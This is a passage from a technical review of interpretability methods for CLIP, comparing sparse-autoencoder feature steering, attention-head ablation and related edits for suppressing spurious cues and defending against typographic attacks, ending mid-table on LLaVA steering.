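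A quarter of the coordinates is 192, and a quarter of the dictionary is 12,288 features. The coordinates therefore reached one word for about every four units, and the features one word for about every 22. The features reached more words because there were more of them, despite their lower success rate. This would still be true if the neurons were the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP block, since a quarter of those, 768, would have reached one word for every 15 units.

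Joseph and colleagues also found similar proportions of steerable units in the SAE and the base model. A large dictionary is still useful because it offers more directions to choose from when trying to promote a particular word. But the experiment doesn't show that training the SAE was necessary. Testing that would require steering along 12,288 random directions and counting the words they promote.

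### Suppressing blond hair and backgrounds

CLIP can classify images using a property that usually accompanies a class but doesn't define it. Waterbirds tests this with photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CelebA contains pictures of celebrities, and the task here is to classify gender, with hair colour as the misleading cue. Class and cue divide each dataset into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group CLIP classifies least accurately, such as land birds on water.

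To suppress a cue, Joseph and colleagues divided the training images into those with the cue (A) and those without it. At each layer, they selected every feature j for which

average fⱼ with A > average fⱼ without A + τ

and set the selected features to zero. They tried many values of the threshold τ on a validation set. In the strict condition, they chose the τ that was best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed condition, they put the worst group first and accepted a loss of up to 4% in the others. The table gives the best test results for ViT-B/32, with layers numbered from 0.

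| Dataset | Condition | Layer | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No edit | | 92.78 | 77.78 |
| CelebA | Strict | 7 | 93.61 | 81.11 |
| CelebA | Strict | 8 | 93.47 | 81.11 |
| CelebA | Relaxed | 9 | 94.72 | 86.67 |
| Waterbirds | No edit | | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Waterbirds | Strict | 2 | 68.99 | 24.61 |
| Waterbirds | Relaxed | 5 | 70.07 | 36.60 |

In the paper's main table, the overall accuracy of 71.95% and the 24.61% next to it come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 71.95% lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

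These percentages are consistent with worst groups of 180 images in CelebA and 642 in Waterbirds. If those sizes are right, CLIP classified six more faces and 14 more birds correctly than before with the strict edits, and 16 more faces and 91 more birds with the relaxed ones. The strict CelebA result is more credible than a gain of six images would be on its own, because none of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE that Joseph and colleagues tested lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, only five of 36 combinations raised it, and two lowered it.

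Zeroing random features almost never changed worst-group accuracy. This suggests that Joseph and colleagues added the reconstruction error back, since otherwise even zeroing irrelevant features should have changed it. However, random features are a fairly weak control, because a few hundred of the 49,152 features are active on a typical patch, so most randomly chosen features are already at zero. Random features with the same total activation as the selected ones would make a better comparison.

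Applying the selection rule to the base model's units instead of SAE features raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy to at most 78.89% in the strict condition and 80.56% in the relaxed one. On Waterbirds, the same rule left both accuracies unchanged at all 12 layers. The search most likely produced thresholds so high that no unit was selected, so the CelebA comparison is better evidence that SAE features isolate a cue more cleanly than units do.

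The small strict gain on Waterbirds may be partly due to how the paper defines the cue. A stands for a water background, so the rule selects features that are more active with water and leaves those for land in place. If CLIP's worst group was water birds on land, those pictures contained little of what the edit removed. Selecting features for both backgrounds would show whether this matters.

### Whether middle layers are best

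Joseph and colleagues report that suppression works best in the middle layers. They suggest that backgrounds, which cover much of the picture, are easiest to separate early, before later layers mix them with other information. Local details such as blond hair may become separable later.

The strict results hardly distinguish between layers. On CelebA, the SAE trained on ImageNet with an L1 penalty reached the same worst-group accuracy, 80.56%, at layers 7, 8 and 11, with one fewer correctly classified face than the best SAE. On Waterbirds, the best strict result came from layer 2, near the start of the network.

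The relaxed results support the claim better for CelebA than for Waterbirds. On CelebA, five SAEs with different training data and sparsity settings all did best at layer 7, 8 or 9, while the best layers for three SAEs on Waterbirds were 1, 5 and 6. Backgrounds seem easier to suppress at earlier layers than hair colour, as Joseph and colleagues propose, but two cues in one model are too few to establish a rule about diffuse and local concepts.

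A layer that encodes the cue clearly can still look unsuitable if its SAE reconstructs activations poorly or has no separate feature for the cue. Comparing layers by their best test results can also mislead, because the maximum of many noisy results tends to be too high. Choosing the layer and SAE on the validation images, then reporting a single test result, would avoid this bias.

### Removing the heads that respond to places

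For Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the text descriptions that TEXTSPAN had assigned to CLIP's attention heads, selected the heads whose descriptions concerned geography or the setting of an image, and mean-ablated those heads' direct effects. They compared this with ablating ten random heads, for which they reported the best of five trials. All three models come from OpenCLIP.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) after ablating | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
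|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L/14, ten random heads account for 10 of the 25 points. This control is unusually strict because only the best trial is reported, and a random draw can include heads that respond to places. When Gentile and colleagues removed random directions within heads of the same kind of model, worst-group accuracy fell slightly. The 15-point advantage over random heads therefore probably underestimates what the head labels contribute.

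The table shows where accuracy rose or fell among the four groups, giving each group's accuracy before and after the location heads were ablated.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Water birds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Land birds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
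| Land birds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Accuracy rose in all three models when the bird and background didn't match. It fell for water birds on water, as expected if the ablation removes background information that had helped CLIP classify them correctly. In ViT-L/14, that drop was only one percentage point, and overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%.

A good deal of background information remains after the ablation, though. ViT-L/14 had recognised land birds 47 percentage points more often on land than on water, and the ablation reduced this gap to 22 points. Other heads may carry the remaining information, or the heads' descriptions may have failed to identify some location heads.

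ViT-H/14 also recognises water birds poorly even on water, and the ablation doesn't fix this. Afterwards, it still misses more than half of the water birds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 6 points, but that figure doesn't show that the model became much less dependent on the background for land birds.

Waterbirds also doesn't measure what the model loses on tasks where location matters. Telling beaches from forests, for example, requires the information that these ablations suppress. The edit suits tasks where the background is known to be irrelevant, and researchers should test the edited model on other tasks before using it more widely.

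### Comparing head ablation with feature suppression

On Waterbirds, removing location heads gained 25 points and the strict suppression of SAE features gained 2. This doesn't make heads the better target, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | SAE features | Location heads |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 |
| Worst group before the edit | 22.43% | 47.7% |
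| Place of the edit | Stream state at one layer | Direct effects in the last four layers |
| Replacement value | Zero | Average over images |
| Later blocks | Receive the edited state | Have already run |
| Selection | Activation difference on labelled images | Text descriptions, judged by hand |

The strict condition also required good overall accuracy, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues accepted any loss of accuracy from removing the heads they had marked. The relaxed condition, which gave the 14-point gain, is closer to their setting. A fair test would apply both edits to the same model, using the same class descriptions.

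The two methods also need different kinds of knowledge. Joseph and colleagues need images labelled for the cue, and labels for both class and cue to choose the threshold. With such labels, a simpler option without an SAE would be to average the stream states of images with blond hair and of images without it, take the difference between the two averages as a direction, and subtract it. The head method needs no labelled Waterbirds images, but someone has to know that the background is the problem and decide which descriptions refer to places. These decisions leave some room for judgement, especially for heads with mixed descriptions.

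### Other ways to choose what to remove

A feature can be strongly associated with a cue without influencing the answer. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, therefore look for features that affect each other and the prediction. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the MLP blocks with sparse features. For features s and t, they compute a weight w from the transcoder's matrices, which measures how strongly s writes along the direction that t reads, and then multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active:

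ŵ(s → t) = share(s and t active) × w(s → t)

A pair with w = 2 that is active together in 1% of cases gets 0.02, while a pair with w = 0.5 that is active together in 20% gets 0.1. This prevents pairs with large weights from dominating the result when their features are rarely active together.

Chen and colleagues tested the weights on 50 ImageNet classes by mean-ablating the ten most important upstream features of each class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they ranked features by w alone and to 50% when they used only the shared activations, so combining the two finds more influential features than using either alone. Ablating random features raised accuracy to 66%, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little in this test.

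The same weights can help researchers find misleading cues that nobody has labelled, by comparing the strength of the connection between two features to how often they occur together. To correct a particular prediction, Chen and colleagues trace which features influenced it and change those features. They report that this outperforms existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds.

One can also edit the final image vector, after the residual stream ends. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits this vector into learned concepts, uses text descriptions to find the misleading ones, and rebuilds the vector from the others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%.

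Rebuilding the vector from concepts discards the part that the concepts don't capture, which could change the classification. As a check, the paper also rebuilds the vectors from all the concepts, and average accuracy on Waterbirds stays close to that of the original vectors. The gain therefore seems to come from leaving out the background concepts. Editing the final vector is simple and changes the similarity scores predictably, but it can't show at which layer CLIP combined the bird with its background.

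### Amplifying whatever is active

The edits so far need a target concept. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, propose Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which strengthens all the features an SAE finds in an image and needs no labels. They train a TopK SAE on the class token's state after the last layer. For each new image, they multiply the active features by γ, decode the result, and subtract the ordinary reconstruction:

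v = (γ − 1) Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

The method adds λv to the original state x and rescales the sum to the length of x. The rescaling makes practically no difference at this point in the network, because neither the final normalisation nor cosine similarity depends on a vector's length.

The edit has a simple geometric meaning. The SAE's reconstruction is x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + b, where training starts with b at the average state. With α = λ(γ − 1), it follows that

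x + λv = x + α (x − b) − α ε(x)

Apart from an error term, VS2 thus moves each state further from the average, which amplifies what distinguishes the image and leaves what all the images have in common unchanged. If x = (3, 4), b = (1, 2), α = 0.5 and the reconstruction is exact, the state moves by 0.5 × (2, 2) to (4, 5).

The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) for ViT-B/32. CUB-200 contains 200 bird species, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

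| State used | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.07 | 51.76 | 56.64 |
| SAE reconstruction | 58.22 | 48.08 | 36.33 |
| Reconstruction with features × 1.5 | 62.69 | 49.41 | 39.49 |
| VS2 | 64.52 | 52.69 | 58.14 |

In the second row, reconstruction error causes a loss of 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet. VS2 avoids most of this damage because it keeps the original state. In ViT-B/16, it gained 4.12 points on CIFAR-100, 1.08 on CUB-200 and 1.84 on Tiny-ImageNet.

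It is less clear whether these gains come from sparse features. If the SAE reconstructed each state exactly, the features would drop out of the formula, leaving x + α(x − b), which requires only the state x and the dataset's average state b. Any benefit specific to the SAE must therefore come from what it fails to reconstruct, since leaving that part out could help if it is mostly noise for the task. Moving each state away from the average without an SAE would test this, but the main results don't include that comparison.

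VS2 is harmful when the SAE reconstructs its input badly. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the error by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared length of ε(x) divided by the squared distance of x from the average. With one SAE trained on all three datasets, VS2 in ViT-B/32 gained 3.56 points on CIFAR-100, where the FVU was about 0.21, but lost 2.95 on CUB-200, where it was about 1.93. The square root of the FVU gives the length of the error relative to the intended shift. This ratio is 0.46 for CIFAR-100 and 1.39 for CUB-200, so the error was larger than the shift on CUB-200.

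They therefore switch steering off for images with a high FVU. On photographs of aircraft, which this SAE wasn't trained on, VS2 without the check lowered accuracy from 24.87% to 18.57%. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of the FVU on training images left almost all the aircraft unsteered and restored accuracy to 24.87%. The check can also lower accuracy. On EuroSAT's satellite images, a stricter threshold steered 54% of the images and reached 30.39%, below both the original model (31.61%) and steering without a check (30.76%).

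Amplifying every feature also strengthens those irrelevant to the task, such as features for the background. To estimate what a better selection of features could achieve, Chatzoudis and colleagues found the 50 most similar training images for each test image. They then amplified the features that were more active in neighbours of the expected class than in the other neighbours. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.96% to 85.40% when they used the neighbours' true labels, and to 79.14% when they used labels predicted by CLIP.

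Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that useful features exist and that the main difficulty is selecting them. But plain CLIP vectors, used in the same way without an SAE, reached 84.12% and 78.97%. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and true labels, the plain vectors did better than the SAE features, at 80.38% against 73.27%. Most of the improvement evidently comes from the neighbours and their labels, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the SAE features.

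### Reweighting concepts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes CLIP's weights, so its effects are permanent and harder to trace than those of a single edit. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use an SAE to limit which concepts may change. They train it on the final image vectors of the original model, freeze it, and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

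λ₁ ‖Δr − D Δs‖² + λ₂ (1/p) Σₖ |sₖ|, over features k that were inactive before

Δr is the change in the image vector, Δs is the change in the activations of the p features, D is the matrix of their directions, and sₖ is a feature's new activation. The first term penalizes changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalizes activating new features, but not strengthening or weakening those that were already active. For one picture of a pirate ship, the original model's strongest feature was for schooners, and the model predicted that class. After fine-tuning, the pirate ship feature was the strongest, the schooner feature was weaker but still active, and the prediction was correct.

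Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on four variants of the dataset, which include sketches and unusually difficult photographs. They compared their penalty with a simpler one, λ‖Δr‖², which penalizes all changes to the image vector equally. Feature overlap is the fraction of active features that the original and fine-tuned models share.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | Average of four variants (%) | Feature overlap |
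|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 59.5 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 0.19 |
| Simple penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 0.67 |
| SAE penalty | 82.9 | 64.6 | 0.78 |

Both penalties keep the gain on ImageNet and improve accuracy on the variants. Their results differ by only 0.1 points, which is no more than the variation between training runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the advantage marginal. The higher overlap confirms that the SAE penalty works as designed, since it directly discourages new features. The difference was larger on wildlife photographs from iWildCam, where the original model performs badly and has more to learn. The SAE penalty scored 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6) on the shifted test images, and the simple penalty scored 34.7.

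The method's results also depend on the dictionary. Allowing 32 active features instead of 16 lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, from 52.6% to 46.3%, although retuning the penalty weights might recover some of the lost accuracy.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the original SAE had an FVU of 1.28, so it reconstructed the new image vectors less accurately than if it had output their average every time. With either penalty, the FVU stayed between 0.23 and 0.25, close to the original 0.22. Feature directions from the original CLIP may therefore be unusable for steering a fine-tuned version, and measuring the FVU is a quick way to check before editing anything.

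## Written words in images, studied with several methods

Visible text is a useful concept for comparing kinds of evidence because researchers have looked for representations of it in CLIP's image vector, in SAE features and in attention heads. Text also misleads CLIP in a way that is easy to measure. If someone writes "Goose" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

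### Separating spelling from meaning in the image vector

In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that attaching a paper labelled "iPad" to an apple shifted CLIP's prediction towards the written word. They also found multimodal neurons, which respond to different forms of one concept, such as a picture of an object and a picture of its written name. These neurons suggest that CLIP mixes the look of a word with its meaning, but other parts of the network could still separate them.

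In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) first used ViT-B/32 to classify photographs without the text encoder, by comparing them with pictures of the written class names. Accuracy was 10.58% on ImageNet and 15.58% on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Guessing would give less than 0.3% on either. CLIP's image encoder therefore represents a picture of a word and a picture of what it means in partly similar ways, although ordinary zero-shot classification with simple prompts was more accurate, at 56.72% and 37.25%.

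CLIP can also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of a string and 20,000 candidate texts, it found the right text for 76.38% of real words and 61.77% of random letter sequences, so it must encode something about the letters themselves.

Materzyńska and colleagues trained linear projections of the image and text vectors to separate the two abilities. Each training example combined a photograph, its class name, a random string, a picture of that string, and the photograph with the string written on it. The "forget to spell" projection moves the photograph with writing closer to the original and away from the string. The "learn to spell" projection does the opposite. A penalty keeps the directions in each projection close to orthogonal. The table gives accuracy in percent on their validation data.

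| | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 512 | 64 | 256 |
| ImageNet photographs | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| ImageNet photographs with added text | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
| Matching pictures of real words to text | 76.27 | 91.89 | 1.39 |
| Matching pictures of random letters to text | 61.88 | 88.15 | 0.09 |

The 64-dimensional projection is better than the full vector for recognising written words, but it can hardly be used to recognise objects. The other projection can barely be used to recognise words, and it reduces the performance drop caused by adding text to images from 23.7 points to 9.8. However, it lowers performance on ordinary photographs by 6.4 points. Some of that loss may come from halving the number of dimensions, and testing a random 256-dimensional projection would help to measure how much.

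Like a probe, a trained projection doesn't show which parts of the network put the information there.

### Suppressing text features in the last layer

Joseph and colleagues used an SAE on the last layer of ViT-B/32 for the same purpose. They compared ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, with a copy in which they had written a misleading word on every picture. As in their experiments with hair colour and backgrounds, they selected the features whose average activation was more than 1 higher on the altered pictures. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. A similarity of 0.2 is high in the stream, because random directions there are almost at right angles.

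The final set had 495 of the 49,152 features. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues compared this approach with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui published in 2023. Defense-Prefix adds a trained token before the class name in the prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

The table gives the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly. RTA-100 has 1,000 images with real and synthetic attacks. PAINT has about 110 pictures of everyday objects with handwritten notes, and the set from Materzyńska and colleagues has 180.

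| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks. But the SAE alone leads only on PAINT, where its lead of 0.01 amounts to about one picture. The combination scores best on the third benchmark and ties for best on the other two.

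Defense-Prefix changes only the text side, so its success means that the image vectors of many attacked images still contain information about the object, but the original class prompts fail to pick it out.

Suppressing SAE features in the last layer, like applying the trained projections, removes text information after CLIP has processed the written words. Researchers have to look at the attention heads to find out how that information reached the class token.

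### Heads that attend to text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first trained linear probes on the class token of OpenCLIP models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. One probe predicted the object in an image, and the other predicted a misleading word written on it. Object accuracy rose gradually with depth, while word accuracy stayed low in the first half of the network, then rose steeply to over 99% at the last layer. Accuracy usually rose after an attention block and fell after an MLP block, so Hufe and colleagues searched for the source of the word information among the attention heads.

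They scored each head by how much the class token attends to text through it:

T = Σₓ (attention to text patches in x) / (attention to all patches in x)

where x runs over 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.6 to itself, 0.3 to text patches and 0.1 to other patches. That image contributes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also score well, so the score alone can't identify a text head. Hufe and colleagues therefore went through the heads from the highest score down and zeroed each one's output to the class token. They kept a head in the set only if removing it raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images, where the text appeared at random positions. The search stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to raise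 accuracy on attacked images. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

In the selected heads, they also set the class token's attention to itself and divided the rest among the patches in the original proportions. Raising this attention made CLIP more likely to classify the image by the object, and lowering it made CLIP more likely to classify the image by the written word.

In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head was head 5 of layer 6, counting from 0. Its total attention to patches distinguished images with added text from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.887. Ordinary ImageNet pictures with unusually high values contained watermarks or copyright tags, which is good evidence that the head responds to real text as well as to the added text.

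### Scoring heads with random directions

A head can attend to text without passing on anything about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore also considered the content that a head takes from each patch. They drew random directions u in the head's output space, 16 for each dimension. If vⱼ is the content from token j, αⱼ its attention weight and o = Σ αⱼvⱼ the head's output, the attribution of token j is

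αⱼ (vⱼ · u − o · u)

This is the derivative of o · u with respect to the token's attention score before the softmax. It is positive if more attention to the token would increase the output along u.

Suppose four patches have attention weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values of vⱼ · u are 5, 2, 4 and 0. Then o · u is 3.4, and the attributions are 0.64, −0.14, 0.18 and −0.68. Liu and colleagues replace negative attributions with zero, then average over the text patches and the other patches separately. If the first two patches contain text, the average is 0.32 for text patches and 0.09 for the others. The text attribution score is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.09) ≈ 0.78.

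The method may not need any of its random directions to match a text concept, although the paper justifies using them by the chance that some will. For normally distributed directions, the expected positive attribution of token j is proportional to αⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖. The score averaged over many directions should therefore depend mostly on how much attention the text gets and how much its content differs from the head's total output. This is approximate, because the method computes the ratio before averaging. The dependence on attention and content would also explain why four random seeds gave the same accuracies for ViT-B/16, to one decimal place, on all four attack datasets.

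Liu and colleagues selected heads in the last 20% of layers whose scores were well above the average for their layer. In these heads, they made the class token attend only to itself. Unlike in Dyslexify, a selected head can still write to the class token, but it passes it no information from the patches.

In ViT-H/14, changing 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. Changing only four raised it to 66.5%, more than half of that gain, with no loss on clean images.

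### Scoring heads with learned features

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, replaces the random directions with a separate dictionary of sparse features for each head. It also introduces a way to find text heads without adding text to any picture. For each feature, the researchers compute clarity, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate it most. A feature for Siamese cats has high clarity because its images are similar, while a text feature has low clarity because it responds to images as varied as book covers, product labels and street signs. A head counts as a text head if its average clarity is unusually low for its layer.

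Clarity fails when the same few words recur across the images. When Liu and colleagues wrote one of five words on each picture, CLIP's vectors for pictures with the same word were similar. In ViT-H/14, the ranking of heads by clarity no longer correlated with how much suppressing each head helped. The correlation remained when the image vectors came from DINOv2, which was trained without text.

The selected heads seem to respond to the form of writing rather than to readable words. Text attribution scores from scrambled letter shapes ranked the heads in almost the same order as scores from real words, with a correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, rankings from blank borders predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as rankings from real words. Some of the supposed text heads in ViT-B/16 may therefore attend to the edges of images, where the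 method places its text.

Individual features are more specific. In one test, Liu and colleagues wrote words from a list of 100 on the pictures. For 69% of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16, at least half of the feature's top ten images had the same word on them. The heads may attend to anything that looks like writing and still pass on information about which word it is.

### Robustness gained and reading ability lost

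The head methods are easiest to compare on RTA-100, the largest of the three standard benchmarks, where the unedited models score nearly the same in all the papers. The table gives accuracy in percent for OpenCLIP models. The last column is the average change on ordinary ImageNet-100 images, in percentage points. Hufe and colleagues reported the Dyslexify results themselves.

| Method | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 | bigG/14 | Clean images |
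|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 61.0 | |
| Defense-Prefix | 65.6 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 58.1 | 67.8 | −0.1 |
| Dyslexify | 68.3 | 71.0 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 72.9 | −0.2 |
| Random directions | 68.7 | 68.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 75.7 | −0.5 |
| Learned features, text attribution | 68.7 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 66.0 | 75.8 | −0.4 |
| Learned features, clarity | 66.1 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 67.2 | 74.7 | −1.0 |

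All the head methods beat Defense-Prefix on this benchmark. The two newer approaches beat Dyslexify most clearly in ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, while Dyslexify is better in ViT-L/14. Learned features hardly improve on random directions, which fits the idea that the text attribution score doesn't depend on finding meaningful concepts. The dictionaries are more useful for clarity, which needs no added text.

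The second paper's largest gain is 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the pictures from Materzyńska and colleagues. Results on this benchmark are harder to compare across papers. The unedited ViT-B/16 scores 52.2% on it in one paper by Liu and colleagues and 46.2% in the other, so the two papers probably used different selections of images.

Comparisons with random heads support the choice of heads. Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set selected by clarity. On ImageNet-100 pictures with added text, the average effect of the random sets ranged from −5.1 points in ViT-B/16 to +7.9 in ViT-H/14, while suppressing the selected heads gained 18.6 and 23.3 points respectively. On clean images, the random sets lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, much more than the selected heads did. The evidence is weakest for ViT-bigG/14, where suppressing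 the selected heads gained 12.8 points and suppressing the best random set gained 12.6.

ViT-bigG/14 is also an exception to the abstract's claim of at most 1% accuracy loss, since its accuracy on clean images fell by 3.3 points with the clarity selection. Suppressing a head only when its output was larger than is usual for images without text reduced this loss to 0.4 points. The average gain on RTA-100 across the five models fell only from 14.8 to about 12.6 points.

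The attacks can matter in practice. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions and found that adding text to the images lowered its accuracy by up to 22%. Removing the text heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of lost reading ability, because recognising ImageNet's classes rarely requires reading. Materzyńska and colleagues measured the loss directly and found that their "forget to spell" projection removed nearly all of the model's reading ability. Liu and colleagues expect their edit to make the model worse at reading signs and labels, but leave measuring this to future work. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models for uses where preventing manipulation matters more than recognising text.

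### Whether the methods find the same components

The methods show the same general route. Text information starts in the patches, heads in the second half of the network carry it to the class token, and it ends up in the image vector along directions that a linear map can separate. Interventions at each of these points weaken the attack. Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto patches with words, and their result also fits this route, because the move probably disrupted the text information before the heads could carry it to the class token.

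The evidence for particular heads is less consistent. Dyslexify's highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6. The newer methods can't select that head because they consider only the last 20% of layers (layers 10 and 11 in ViT-B/16), yet accuracy on RTA-100 is almost the same. Perhaps Dyslexify also removes some of the late heads, or the class token picks up text in several steps and blocking any of them helps. Comparing the full lists of heads for one model would test the first explanation. To test the second, researchers could remove only the layer-6 head and check whether the late heads still attend to text.

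Liu and colleagues also computed scores for the whole second half of two models. In ViT-B/16, the heads that focus on text were spread fairly evenly across these layers, while ViT-H/14 had a gap between layers 22 and 26. A search limited to the last layers may therefore miss some of these heads in smaller models, even if it finds enough to defend against attacks.

It is also unknown whether the heads write along the directions found at the output, because the trained projections and the SAE come from ViT-B/32 and the head studies used other models. Applying the "learn to spell" method to a model from the head studies would show how much of the selected heads' direct effect lies in the spelling dimensions.

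### Why text is an easier case than most

Text is easier to study than most visual concepts. A researcher can add any word to any photograph, knowing exactly which patches it covers, and compare the same scene with and without it. Each test image also has two known answers, the object and the word. Most other concepts are harder to isolate. For example, changing someone's apparent age alters much of the face, and a count such as three isn't located in particular patches.

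Text also looks different from most of its surroundings and is usually unrelated to the object in the picture. Removing information about text from CLIP therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, whereas removing gender information also made it worse at recognising nurses. So the small loss of accuracy from suppressing text is weak evidence that other concepts are as easy to isolate.

Artificial examples can mislead, even for text. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect text they had added to images. It separated their test images perfectly but missed real writing in many ordinary photographs. The defences still worked on photographs of handwritten notes, so they don't depend entirely on artefacts of the added text. For concepts that are harder to add to a picture, researchers may not have comparable real examples to check against.

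## Steering image generators and language models that read CLIP

Some image generators use the image vector from CLIP's encoder as a description of the picture to produce, and language models such as LLaVA use its patch tokens to answer questions about an image. Researchers can therefore edit CLIP's activations and look for the effect in the generated picture or caption. An edit can only work if it changes the activations that the other model receives.

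### Which activations the other model receives

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels to encode images. LLaVA takes the states of the 576 patch tokens after the second-to-last layer (layer 22, counting from 0). A small connector network, here a two-layer MLP, maps each state from 1,024 dimensions to the 4,096 dimensions in which the language model Vicuna represents words. Vicuna processes the mapped states together with the words of the user's question.

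Edits to layer 23, the final normalisation, the projection P or the image vector therefore do not reach Vicuna. Suppressing text features in CLIP's last layer, as Joseph and colleagues did to defend ViT-B/32 against typographic attacks, would leave LLaVA's answers unchanged. Editing the class token after layer 22 would also leave them unchanged, but an earlier edit to it can affect the patch tokens through attention.

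Some image generators use CLIP's image vector as a guide. They are usually diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. An edit to CLIP's patch tokens affects the picture only if later attention heads carry it to the class token, from which the image vector is computed. Because the generator gets just one vector for the whole image, it is hard to change one of two dogs without changing the other.

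### Editing the image vector to change a picture

The first demonstrations with image generators, in 2024, used an SAE trained on CLIP's final image vectors. The SAE splits an existing picture's vector into features, a person changes the activations of some features, and a generator such as Kandinsky 2.2 turns the new vector into a picture. Lowering a fog feature's activation thinned the fog, and lowering the activations of features for an animal made the animal smaller until it disappeared.

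A single picture activated dozens of features, several of which represented nearly the same thing. Clustering features with similar directions and moving each cluster as a unit gave more useful controls. The edited pictures are strong evidence that the features have visual meaning, but they were selected examples, presented without a success rate or a comparison with random directions. They also come from editing the image vector, so they don't show how the residual stream represents fog or animals.

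### Inserting and removing concepts in LLaVA's answers

To steer LLaVA, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on patch-level states from layer 22, using two random tokens per ImageNet image. They then set one feature to a value α on every token, decoded the result and passed it to the connector, without changing Vicuna or the question.

In one example, LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a short love poem. As α increased for a feature that responds to pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became a poem about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. With a photo of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, while it still described the strawberries. Zero already means that the feature is absent, so a negative value goes beyond removing it and pushes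 the state to a place that the SAE would not normally produce.

Pach and colleagues measured how well steering worked for 100 features. To test insertion, they raised a feature's value and gave LLaVA ten requests, such as to invent a holiday. To test suppression, they set the feature to a negative value and asked LLaVA to describe images. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. The researchers compared their method with difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between the average states of images with and without the concept.

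| Criterion (% of answers) | SAE feature | Difference-in-means |
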